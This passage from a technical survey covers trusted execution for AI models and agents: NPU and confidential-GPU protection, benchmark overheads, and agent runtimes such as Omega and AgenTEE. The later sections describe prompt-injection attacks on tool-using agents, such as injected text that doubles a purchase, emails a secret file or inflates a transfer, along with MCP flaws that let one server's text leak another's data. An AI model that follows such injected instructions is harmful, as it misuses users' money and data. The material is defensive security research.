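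Interrupts were the main source of delay. When the NPU reaches an operation it can't perform, it interrupts the processor, which takes over. The main operating system handles all interrupts, so each one requires leaving the protected machine and returning to it. ASGARD reorders the computation to group the operations that the NPU can't perform. In one small transformer, this reduced the number of exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown from 33.9% to 3.3%.

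ASGARD's protection added 2.01% to the running time of MobileNetV1, an image classifier, excluding the time to pass messages between the app and the virtual machine. ASGARD was 4.3 times as fast as a simulated version of ShadowNet, which keeps part of a model in the secure world and sends the rest, disguised, to an ordinary accelerator. ASGARD is also more secure, because attackers have found ways to steal partly shielded models.

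ASGARD was tested on much smaller models than the other two systems ran. Its six networks used at most about 55 MB of memory each, and each virtual machine had 512 MB in total. ASGARD also fixes the virtual machine's memory in place while it runs, which would be a burden with an 8 GB model. Interrupts are another possible weakness, because a hostile operating system can send a false one and make the processor continue with unfinished results. Moon and colleagues think extracting weights this way would be difficult, and suggest that the hypervisor could check whether interrupts are genuine.

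ASGARD's hypervisor gives each protected machine an attestation key traceable to the phone's hardware root of trust, a feature that TrustZone's base design lacks. The developer's server sends the model only after checking this key and confirming that the owner has not unlocked the phone's start-up software.

### The NPU in CRONUS was a simulation

Jiang and colleagues tested CRONUS, which later papers sometimes count among the systems that protect NPUs, on a real NVIDIA GPU but a simulated NPU. Its abstract reports less than 7.1% extra computation time on "CPUs, GPUs and NPUs". The NPU was VTA, an open research design, run in a software simulator attached to an emulated Arm machine. The figure of under 2% overhead on NPU operations is therefore a weaker kind of simulator result, because the simulated NPU ran as native code on an Intel server while the Arm processor was emulated, and their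 relative speeds are a poor guide to those on a real device.

CRONUS gives each accelerator its own small operating system in its own partition, so a program has to trust only the accelerators it uses. Most secure worlds instead put every driver into one operating system, where a bug in the GPU driver can expose an NPU job. If an accelerator crashes, CRONUS clears its data and restarts its partition in a fraction of a second, whereas rebooting the whole machine took about two minutes. An agent platform with several kinds of accelerator in one server could use the same arrangement.

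### A card that does not trust its host

Most designs for a separate NPU card start with a TEE on the host's processor and extend it to the card. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) removes the host from the TCB entirely. Its prototype runs on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a data-centre NPU with 32 GB of its own memory.

This is possible because the card has a hardware root of trust, ordinary processor cores that run a small Linux system, and measured boot that accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. The card can therefore attest itself to remote parties and agree keys with them, while the host only relays messages. Dhar and colleagues assume two such parties, a model owner and a data owner, who trust neither each other nor the cloud provider.

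Both encrypt their material before sending it to the card. The card blocks the host's access to the memory holding that material before decrypting it. It then runs the model, encrypts the result, and only then lets the host access the memory holding the result again. Someone who taps the PCI Express bus sees only ciphertext.

Encryption alone would not protect the model's weights, because the host still controls which tasks the card runs. A model reaches the card as a list of tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or copying data. A malicious host could add a task that copies the decrypted weights to memory the host can read. In Ascend-CC, the card verifies the task list and each operation's code before the model starts. Attesting only the firmware would not detect this attack, because the firmware would be running the extra task correctly.

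Dhar and colleagues report that, for inputs of about 2,000 tokens, the overhead is 0.91% for a small GPT-Neo model and 0.028% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, not counting a one-time set-up. The percentage is lower for the larger model because encrypting a prompt and an answer takes very little work compared with running the model. Standard PyTorch programs run without changes.

The design gives the whole card to one customer at a time. Dhar and colleagues argue that sharing would bring little benefit, since the large models they tested filled over 90% of the card's memory. That holds for a busy server, but a customer who occasionally runs a small model would pay for a mostly idle card. The design is also difficult to replicate, because anyone outside Huawei depends on the company to sign and ship firmware with these features. Dhar and most of the team worked at Huawei's research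 centre in Zurich and could modify the firmware themselves.

### From a protected model to a protected agent

The four systems that ran on real NPUs differ most in who can read the user's prompt.

| System | Hardware | Largest kind of model tested | Who can read the prompt besides the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues | Orange Pi 5 Plus | 8 billion parameters | The phone's operating system |
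| FlexServe, Wu and colleagues | NanoPC-T6 | 8 billion parameters | The operating system, unless a secure-world program sends the prompt |
| ASGARD, Moon and colleagues | RK3588S chip | Small vision and text networks | The phone's operating system |
| Ascend-CC, Dhar and colleagues | Ascend 910A card | 13 billion parameters | Nobody outside the card |

All four protect a model, or a single call to it, while the rest of the agent runs outside that protection. Suppose a phone assistant uses TZ-LLM to decide which bill to pay. The weights and the KV cache stay in the secure world, but the app that runs the assistant keeps the user's banking token in normal memory. Malware that controls the operating system can take the token. It can also wait for the model to return a tool call that pays £40 to the electricity company, and change the recipient before the app sends it.

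FlexServe has a partial defence against the second attack. It signs each answer together with a hash of the request, so a remote party can verify that a particular model gave that answer to that request. A bank could refuse a payment whose details don't match the signed answer. But the malware could change the request to pay someone else, and the model's answer would still get a valid signature. To detect this, the bank would need to know the user's original request, which the user typed into an app the malware controls.

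FlexServe would protect both the assistant's prompts and the model's answers if the assistant itself ran in the secure world. But that would add the agent's libraries, memory and tool code to the phone's most trusted software, which TZ-LLM tries to keep small by limiting its NPU driver to 1,000 lines. ASGARD's virtual machines have more room for an agent and already support remote attestation. Prototypes such as AgenTEE address the larger task of enclosing the agent's runtime.

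On a server, Ascend-CC could be combined with a confidential virtual machine. The company with the customer database would run its support agent in the virtual machine. The virtual machine would check the card's attestation before sending it any prompts, and would keep the database password to itself, since the model never needs it. The TCB for the agent, its credentials and its memory would then include the host's processor again, while protection of the model's weights would still depend only on the card.

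## Measured cost of confidential GPUs in data centres

Most large agents run their models on GPUs in data centres, where confidential mode is already commercially available. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, it can reduce a language model's throughput by as little as 1% to 3%, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). But on the same server, one model lost up to 39% of its throughput when it ran on popular serving software without special patches. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor that benefits from low figures, but they published the unfavourable results too.

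### How a prompt reaches the GPU

A confidential GPU only works together with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The virtual machine holds the agent's prompt and runs the GPU's driver. The GPU has no access to the virtual machine's private memory, so all data pass through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can reach. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100, the first NVIDIA GPU with a confidential mode, by intercepting the driver's messages:

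1. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret through SPDM and derive separate keys from it for each channel and direction.
2. The driver encrypts the prompt in private memory and puts the ciphertext in the bounce buffer.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over the PCI Express bus, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.
4. The GPU computes on the plaintext, then encrypts the result and returns it through the bounce buffer.

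Each channel also advances a counter with every message, so the receiver rejects any message the host replays. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's registers from the host, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 returned nonzero values, and NVIDIA has not published what most of those do.

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the GPU's package to probe its memory chips.

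Models too large for one GPU run on several, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The H100 does not encrypt NVLink traffic, so a customer who distrusts the link has to send the traffic through the host. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic.

### Removing the bounce buffer

Under direct device assignment, the virtual machine would attest the GPU, accept it into its TCB and let it read and write private memory directly. Hardware would encrypt the traffic on the bus, so the driver would no longer have to encrypt each transfer in software and copy it through the bounce buffer. Intel's version, TDX Connect, and AMD's version, SEV-TIO, both rely on TDISP.

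This would remove a severe bottleneck. On the B200, a Blackwell GPU, the driver's encryption runs on only one processor core per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s with either one or four threads, and 5.4 GB/s towards the GPU with sixteen. Elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection, and do not explain why the encrypted rate is lower here.

Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues likewise report in *ENCLAVEX* (2026) that NVIDIA did not yet support Intel's or AMD's version on its confidential GPUs. Customers therefore still incur the bounce buffer's overhead. They also cannot use the fast path that lets a network card write directly to GPU memory, which makes it harder to spread one model over several servers.

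### Where a Blackwell GPU loses time

Asad and Grunseid ran each test twice on a server with two Intel processors and eight B200s, changing only the GPUs' confidential mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection.

| Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
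| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and load | 2.8% to 3.6% |
| Eight GPUs, same model, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

The GPU's arithmetic is hardly any slower in confidential mode. On a single GPU, most of the loss comes from giving it commands. Generating a token involves many small GPU programs, called kernels, and the processor normally launches each one separately. A launch took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because each command has to cross an encrypted channel. The added time per step is therefore roughly

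number of launches × 12 microseconds.

To test this estimate, Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B in vLLM, a common serving program, with eight requests at a time. Each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. The extra 2.28 milliseconds corresponds to about 190 launches, close to the roughly 185 that vLLM makes. A program can avoid most launches by recording a sequence of kernels as a "CUDA graph" and starting it with one command. In a synthetic test, recording the full step reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

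Copying each new token back to the CPU also causes delays. SGLang, another serving program, normally copies the token while the GPU works on the next step. Confidential mode forces the copy to finish first, leaving the GPU idle. With 64 requests at once, Qwen3-8B's throughput dropped from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, and the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removes nearly all of this loss. The figure of under 1% comes from a model nine times as large, whose longer steps would hide some of the delay even without the patch. But in another single-GPU test, the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

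With several GPUs, NVLink encryption becomes the main source of overhead. It reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by 11% to 18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect is greatest while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs then exchange large results at every layer. Longer answers spread this overhead over more tokens, so the performance loss for MiniMax-M2.7 fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token ones. These figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Another run with 2,048-token answers gave 4.8%, and the 2.8% to 3.6% in the table comes from two sets of five runs.

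Splitting the model over four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput. On eight GPUs, there was no measurable loss with up to eight simultaneous requests, but the loss was 5.4% with 64 or more.

### Older GPUs and conflicting percentages

The low figures that people often quote come from two studies of NVIDIA's previous GPU generation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a performance loss below 7% for most typical queries. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the H100, which they attributed to bus transfers and kernel launches.

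The detailed results of the first study, from the vendor Phala Network, look less favourable. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 lost 6.85% of its throughput when it served one request at a time, and its first token took 19% longer. On the newer H200, these figures rose to 8.84% and 21%. The 70-billion-parameter model showed almost no loss on the H100, but it generated only about 2.5 tokens per second, and at that speed a fixed delay of a few milliseconds would make little difference.

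Schambach and colleagues also ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H200. The throughput overhead fell from 62.8% to 35.0% as the batch grew from 1 to 64 requests. They used 8-bit weights and a serving engine that NVIDIA optimises for its own GPUs. Faster software shortens each step, so the same fixed delay makes up a larger share of the step's time. This probably explains part of the gap between the two studies, although neither isolates the cause.

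*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared confidential and normal modes on rented Google Cloud hardware. At fixed request rates, the first token took 21.8% longer in confidential mode for Mistral-7B and 27.8% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput was 15.0% and 17.5% lower, respectively. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by confidential throughput instead of normal throughput.

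The larger model also reached its limit earlier in confidential mode. With 32 requests in progress, the confidential server was full and the normal one was not, so the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds instead of 2.9. Wang and colleagues reasonably say this comparison does not represent steady overhead, but customers of a server near its limit would still have waited. The researchers suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

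### Training on several GPUs

Training can suffer far more because the GPUs have to combine their results in every round. In the common method, each GPU holds a full copy of the model, works on different examples, and passes its proposed changes (gradients) around a ring. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, calculate that n GPUs perform

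4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption and authentication operations per GPU and round, where k is the number of separate exchanges. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 exchanges, which makes 1,704 operations on four GPUs.

With protection, training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Packing the gradients into fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

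These figures come partly from emulation, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for protected training across GPUs. The team wrote its own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. For the language models, the results came within 1.3% on average of those from a real confidential H100, but that test used a single GPU and could not validate the emulated traffic between GPUs. On real Blackwell hardware, which itself encrypts NVLink traffic, Asad and Grunseid measured slowdowns of 11% to 13% on eight GPUs for their two main training runs, and 24% for a model trained with 8-bit arithmetic. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the hardware.

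### Why agents can pay more than the average

Benchmarks usually keep a GPU busy with a steady stream of requests and generate fairly long answers. An agent makes many short calls, each with a long history to read and perhaps a hundred tokens to write. As on a phone, the agent waits for a first token after every tool call, and confidential mode often slows the first token more than it reduces average throughput. Short answers also spread the time spent reading new input over fewer tokens.

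Long contexts increase the loss in some setups but not in others. With 32,000-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 had no measurable loss on eight GPUs. With 256-token answers and the work divided differently across four GPUs, the loss grew from 9.0% for 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% for 32,000-token prompts.

The greatest risk is swapping the KV cache. While an agent waits for a tool, a busy server may move its cache to the main processor's memory to make room for other users. The cache then has to cross the encrypted bus before the agent can continue. In a hypothetical case:

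- An agent makes 30 calls, each with 32,768 tokens of history.
- The cache takes 128 KiB per token, or 4.3 GB in total.
- Each call needs 0.1 seconds to read the new input and 0.6 seconds to write 100 tokens.
- Confidential mode slows this computation by 1%.
- The server finishes reloading the cache before it starts computing.

If S is the size of the cache and B is the speed of the bus, one confidential call takes

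T = 0.7 × 1.01 + S / B seconds.

| Time for 30 calls | Cache stays on the GPU | Server reloads the cache for each call |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, 51.6 GB/s | 21.0 s | 23.5 s |
| Confidential, 10 GB/s | 21.2 s | 34.1 s |
| Confidential, 3.5 GB/s | 21.2 s | 58.0 s |

A server with a nominal 1% overhead could thus take 45% longer, or about two and a half times as long at the lower bus speed. If the agent waits five seconds for each tool call, the whole task would take only 6% longer at 10 GB/s, and the agent's owner might hardly notice. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping weights and caches on the GPU, which means serving fewer agents at once or buying more memory.

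Other parts of an agent stay on the main processor. Chrapek and colleagues found that a kind of document search many agents use was 6% to 7% slower when run entirely inside TDX. They also found that, for a small model with few simultaneous requests, a confidential virtual machine without a GPU could cost less per token than a confidential H100.

### Fast and secure are separate findings

A GPU with a faulty firewall could score just as well in all these tests. Asad and Grunseid assume the security guarantee holds and do not measure how long attestation takes. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which restricts a machine to signed start-up software.

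Gu and colleagues examined the H100's protection and found that its main command channel encrypts the content of commands but leaves most of the surrounding metadata readable. A hostile host could alter some of this metadata to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The duration of some transfers could also reveal their size. They reported these problems to NVIDIA.

### Checking the processor and the GPU together

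The company with the customer-support agent must now check both the virtual machine and the GPU before it releases the database password. The main processor signs a report about the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one about its own firmware and configuration. Software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's report against NVIDIA's certificates and reference values, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.

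If the company checks only the processor, it knows that the approved agent is running but not what is attached to the processor. The operator could supply a GPU with confidential mode off, or a program imitating a GPU. A driver that didn't check the GPU's certificates might agree on encryption keys with the imitation and send it every prompt.

If the company checks only the GPU, it may not notice that a genuine GPU is connected to an ordinary virtual machine. In that case, the operator can read the prompts and the password in the machine's memory before the driver encrypts anything.

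Even two valid reports are not enough if nothing connects them, because the operator could run the approved agent beside a fake GPU and get the second report from a real H100 in another server. Gu and colleagues say the host can move GPUs between virtual machines.

The earlier password protocol needs one more term to prevent this. The measured software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's report and confirms that the report comes from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session. It then hashes the report to a value G and has the processor sign H(n ‖ P ‖ G), where n is the key service's nonce and P is the agent's public key. The key service recomputes the hash from the GPU report it receives. The processor's signature covers the GPU report, and the measurement identifies the software that matched that report to the attached GPU.

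In Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX, a module in the virtual machine's operating-system kernel requests the GPU's attestation report and sends it with the virtual machine's own report to a single service. The service runs in its own TEE and applies the customer's policy. If both reports pass, it gives the module a signing key. The module then hashes the AI application, signs the hash and sends it back. The service releases the application's secrets only after checking the signed hash. This check guards against a cloud administrator who can open a command line inside the confidential virtual machine. The design still depends on the module to take the GPU report from the right GPU.

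Attesting the virtual machine and GPU took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application check added about 0.015 seconds. This delay is negligible when an agent starts, but repeating the full procedure before each of 30 calls would add 35 seconds. The timings exclude the standard signature check, which Schambach and colleagues skipped because their pre-production Intel processor could not pass it. They also installed the module's signing key by hand and skipped any GPU measurements their verifier did not recognise. The verifier ran on the same host as the virtual machine, so the timings include no network delay.

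## Prototype runtimes that put whole agents inside protected hardware

A confidential virtual machine with an attested GPU protects the company's support agent while it runs its model, but the agent also calls tools, keeps notes between sessions and hands work to other agents. The prototypes on real NPUs left most of this work to software outside the protected area, and the GPU benchmarks mostly measured the model. Several research systems from 2025 and 2026 also try to protect tool calls, memory or messages between agents.

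### Many agents in one virtual machine

The obvious way to protect a group of agents is to give each one its own confidential virtual machine. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on an AMD server. Each virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's hardware allows only about 500 of them per server. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 servers, based on Microsoft Azure's request logs, the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 38 seconds for their agent. That was about 22 times as long as with containers, the lightweight packages cloud companies usually use to run such programs.

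Their own system, Omega, runs all the agents inside a single confidential virtual machine. It depends on a feature of AMD SEV-SNP called virtual machine privilege levels, which rank the software inside the machine. For each page of memory, the hardware records which levels may read or write it. Omega uses three levels:

- Level 0 holds a small monitor, which measures the software that starts after it and sets the permissions of the other levels.
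- Level 1 holds the runtime, which controls the disk, the network and the GPU, and the orchestrator, which starts agents, carries their messages and checks their actions against a policy.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the program that runs the language model.

An agent can use the network or the disk only by sending a request to the runtime. Even an attacker who fully controls an agent can't read the orchestrator's memory or change its rules. The levels thus add the sandbox that a confidential virtual machine normally lacks.

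The hardware has too few levels to give each agent its own, so all the agents share level 2. The runtime keeps them apart with ordinary page tables, as an operating system does with its programs. A serious bug in the runtime could therefore expose every agent on the machine.

### Attesting only what has changed

An agent's behaviour depends on its code, the policy, the model and any fine-tuned additions to the model. Hashing all of these for every request would be slow, so Omega hashes each part when loading it and reuses the result. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

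When a user first contacts Omega, the processor signs the same three items as in the password protocol for a server with a GPU, and the user and Omega agree on an encryption key. For each later request, Omega hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these hashes with the stored ones. Attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent and about 0.2 seconds for the input and output. Caching reduces the total to little more than 0.2 seconds for most requests.

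Bodea and colleagues assume that a part behaves as measured once Omega has accepted it, and they don't defend against an attacker who compromises the part later.

They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols. The proof assumes that an attacker can read, change or drop any message on the network. It shows that if a user accepts Omega's report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result for that user's request, and the attacker learned neither the request nor the result. The proof also assumes that the chips' attestation works and that Omega fetches agents and models over secure connections from a trusted registry. It doesn't cover the orchestrator's Python code, where a programming error could still break the guarantee.

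### One tool call through Omega

Suppose the company runs its support agent in Omega, and a customer asks when an order will arrive. The company's policy lets the agent call one function on one server, at most three times per request. In Omega's policy language, the rule would look roughly like this:

allow :- endpointIs("orders") ∧ functionIs("order_status") ∧ le(numCalls("order_status"), 3)

| Step | What happens | What leaves the protected hardware |
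|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The question arrives encrypted, and Omega decrypts it in protected memory | Nothing |
| 2. Planning | The agent sends a prompt to the model service, which runs the model on the GPU and returns a tool call | The prompt and reply cross the bus to the GPU as ciphertext |
| 3. Policy check | The orchestrator compares the server, function, arguments and number of calls with the policy | Nothing |
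| 4. Credential | The caller proves to the order server that it may ask | The credential or a proof based on it, over an encrypted connection |
| 5. Tool call | The runtime sends the call to the order server | The order number and all other arguments, which the server reads in plaintext |
| 6. Result | The server's answer enters the agent's context | Nothing, but outside text comes in |
| 7. Log entry | Omega records the call and the policy decision in protected memory, then writes them to disk | Encrypted log entries, on a disk the operator controls |
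| 8. Answer | Omega returns the answer with the relevant log entries and an attestation report | The answer, encrypted for the user |

If the policy check fails, the orchestrator returns an error to the agent and does not forward the call. If it passes, the order server is the first outside party to see plaintext. Omega cannot control what the server does with the data, so the policy has to limit what the agent may send there.

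Step 4 is the least developed part of the design. Bodea and colleagues require outside services to be authenticated, for example through OAuth, but they don't describe how credentials are stored or when they are released. A developer could put the credential in the agent's memory, but the model might then see it, and an injected instruction could insert it into the arguments of a permitted call. Or the orchestrator could add the credential after the policy check, so that the agent never holds it. This is safer and would fit Omega well, since every tool call already passes through the orchestrator.

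The log may also have a gap, because Omega collects several entries before writing them to disk. This saves time when many agents are busy, but an operator who shuts the machine down between a payment and the next write could leave the payment unrecorded. To prevent this, the runtime would have to log each sensitive call to disk before sending it.

The result in step 6 may contain an injected instruction. Omega checks the agent's next call, whatever led to it, rather than scanning the result for such instructions.

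### How well do the policies work?

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies with an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They put a harmful instruction directly into the model's context and gave the agent three servers with imitation tools. They tried five kinds of attack, each with 20 user prompts, and averaged the results over ten runs. The attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never succeeded with one.

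In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a guitar, and an attacker injects the claim that guitars must be bought in pairs. The policy allows one purchase, so the second call fails. Another attack tries to email the contents of a secret file to a stranger, but a list of permitted addresses blocks it.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researchers designed the attacks and then wrote a policy for each, already knowing which call would be harmful. A fixed rule against a particular call will block it every time. A company has to write correct rules before it knows what an attacker will try. The guitar policy printed in the paper misspells the name of the purchase function in the part that counts calls. If the policy were entered as printed, the rule would presumably count calls to a nonexistent function and never reach its limit, and attestation would confirm that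 the faulty policy was in force.

Some attacks use only permitted calls, so the policy cannot stop them by blocking forbidden ones. In the fifth test, the user wants to transfer $125 and the injected text tells the agent to add $1,000. A fixed rule cannot specify the right amount in advance, so the policy asks the user to confirm the transfer. The 0% result depends on the user noticing the wrong amount.

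An agent can still fail its task even when the attack is blocked. The next table gives the share of prompts for which each model made the correct tool call.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helps a little because the error message lets the model try again. But an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working can still often succeed, especially when the agent uses a small model.

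### What Omega's speed tests left out

The policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical request to the model. On WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use copies of shopping and social-media websites, each turn took 5% to 20% less time with Omega than with a separate confidential virtual machine for every agent. Omega was 36% slower on average than ordinary containers with an unprotected GPU. Its greatest advantage is that a new agent starts in about a tenth of a second, because the virtual machine is already running.

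These tests ran without the privilege levels or the measured boot, because the prototype did not yet include the isolation between levels. Bodea and colleagues separately measured the time to switch between levels and back at about 0.01 milliseconds, and estimated that this would add at most 0.03% to a task. That seems reasonable as an estimate of speed, but it provides no evidence that a hijacked agent would stay confined, because the barrier meant to confine it was missing. The comparison also excludes the time Omega needs to calculate its measurements.

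### A virtual machine for each company

On a phone, the agent, the model and the apps it uses may come from different companies, each with secrets to keep from the others. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, separate them with Arm CCA, whose confidential virtual machines are called realms. The agent runtime, the program that runs the model and each outside application get their own realm. The system starts in four steps:

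1. Each company supplies a public image that contains no secrets, and the phone loads it into a realm.
2. The realm connects to its company's server and presents an attestation report.
3. The company checks the report and sends its secrets, such as model weights, a system prompt or an access key.
4. The companies also check the attestation of the other realms that theirs will work with, and the realms then open protected channels to each other.

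All the agents and the model service in Omega depend on one runtime, whereas in AgenTEE the companies need to trust only the chip and its firmware. The most important part of that firmware, the Realm Management Monitor, has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor that CCA excludes from the TCB. If an attacker takes over the agent, the model's weights and the bank app's access key remain in separate virtual machines.

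However, AgenTEE has no equivalent of Omega's policy check. An injected instruction can make the agent request a payment from the bank app over a properly attested channel, and the bank app must have its own way to accept or reject the request.

The design also protects the user's words less well than the companies' secrets. As with TZ-LLM, the phone's operating system can read both the prompt and the answer. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users trust their own phones, so the design doesn't protect users from malware on those phones.

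### Shared memory that the hypervisor can't read

An agent split over several confidential virtual machines normally has to encrypt every message between them. Each machine has private memory, which no other machine can read, and memory it shares with the hypervisor. The machines can exchange data only through the shared memory, where the hypervisor could read unencrypted messages.

AgenTEE uses an earlier solution by some of the same researchers. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changes Arm CCA's firmware so that realms can share a region of memory that the hypervisor and all other realms cannot access. The realm that creates the region chooses which realms may join and whether they may write to it or only read. Another realm gets access only if it and the creator have named each other, and the creator can withdraw access at any time.

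The two realms therefore need identifiers that nobody can forge. CCA's firmware identifies a realm by the physical address of its description in memory, which the hypervisor controls. After one realm approved another, a hostile hypervisor could shut down the approved realm and start a malicious one at the same address. CAEC's firmware gives every new realm a fresh identifier and includes it in the attestation report. Each realm's owner checks the other realm's report to confirm that it is running the expected software, then passes that realm's identifier to its own realm. A replacement realm would have a different identifier, so it couldn't join.

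CAEC needed 1,825 more lines of firmware, an increase of about 6%. In tests, exchanging messages through the protected region used up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting them with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The advantage was greatest for large messages because encrypting more data takes more cycles. Sending messages with CAEC was about as fast as sending them unencrypted through ordinary shared memory.

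Realms can also share one copy of a model. If n realms each need a model of size M and other memory of size o, sharing reduces the total from n(M + o) to M + no. The fraction saved is

(n − 1)M / (n(M + o)).

Two realms can therefore save at most half of their memory this way, and three at most two-thirds. The measured savings ranged from 16.6% for two realms with a small GPT-2 model to 44.4% for three realms with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where memory use fell from 7,800 to 4,330 MB. Generating text was as fast with the shared copy as with a private one. But the realms have to use the same model, and its owner has to let all of them read it, so two competitors with their own secret models would save nothing.

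Unlike encrypted messages, shared memory lets a realm with write access change a message after its partner has checked it but before the partner acts on it. The receiving program should therefore copy each message into private memory before checking it. In *CAEC*, Abdollahi and colleagues leave such precautions to whoever designs the communication between realms.

The same idea would not work on the AMD hardware that Omega uses. AMD's processors record a single owner for each protected page and block all other virtual machines from accessing it, so sharing would require new hardware. Agents on such a server can exchange unencrypted data efficiently only if they run in the same virtual machine, as they do in Omega. Intel TDX hardware has no such restriction, according to *CAEC*, but Intel would have to change its firmware.

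### What AgenTEE's 5.15% measures

The researchers report that AgenTEE is less than 5.15% slower than running the same agent in ordinary processes. No commercial device supported Arm CCA when they tested it, so they used OpenCCA, a research prototype that runs on a cheap development board, the Radxa Rock 5B. OpenCCA splits the board's ordinary software environment in two and uses one half to stand in for CCA's protected world. It runs CCA's firmware and switches between the two halves, but the board lacks the hardware check that would keep the operating system out of a realm's memory. The measured slowdown is therefore an estimate of what protection would add on real CCA hardware.

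The model ran on the board's processor cores, without an NPU or a GPU. The researchers tested a chatbot and a travel planner with two small models and took the median of nine queries.

| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | AgenTEE | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 98.25 s | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 289.55 s | 4.2% |
| Travel planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 170.77 s | 4.2% |
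| Travel planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 485.18 s | 4.9% |

Abdollahi and colleagues give 4.08% for the last row, which doesn't match the times they report, but the corrected figure is still below 5.15%. They also ran the agents in ordinary virtual machines, and AgenTEE was at most 2.5% slower than that. For the chatbot with GPT-2, running in an ordinary virtual machine accounted for more than half of the slowdown. Passing messages between the chatbot and the model took about 0.03 seconds per query.

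Eight minutes would be too long to wait for a travel plan on a real phone. Phones have faster processors, and Arm plans to extend CCA so that a realm can take control of a GPU or an NPU. But running the model faster also makes fixed delays a larger share of the total time, as happened with confidential GPUs, so the overhead may not stay near 5%. The TZ-LLM and FlexServe prototypes suggest that most of the work on a phone is loading the model and sharing the NPU with other apps, neither of which AgenTEE's tests included.

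The tests measured only the exchange between the agent and its model. No third-party application ran in its own realm, and the figure doesn't include a tool call.

### Checking who runs a tool

A protected agent also needs to verify the identity of any tool server it connects to. Omega's designers say that attesting tool servers defends against impostors and tools with poisoned descriptions. They didn't test these attacks because they believe the design prevents them. But a server that doesn't run in a TEE has no hardware to sign its measurement, so the agent needs another way to identify it.

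Maloyan and Namiot (2026) find in *Breaking the Protocol* that the first version of MCP offers very little protection. A server declares its own capabilities, and the agent can't verify them. The protocol doesn't isolate servers from each other, so text from one server can make the agent leak another server's data. A server can also ask the agent's model to complete a prompt and label that prompt as the user's. None of the three applications they examined showed users the difference between these prompts and their own.

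Installing a server is also risky. Of 127 installation guides surveyed, 73% told users to run code directly from a web address without checking its integrity.

Their proposed extension, AttestMCP, has four main parts:

- Each server presents a certificate that lists its permitted capabilities.
- Every message carries a keyed hash, a timestamp and a nonce, so that nobody can alter or replay it.
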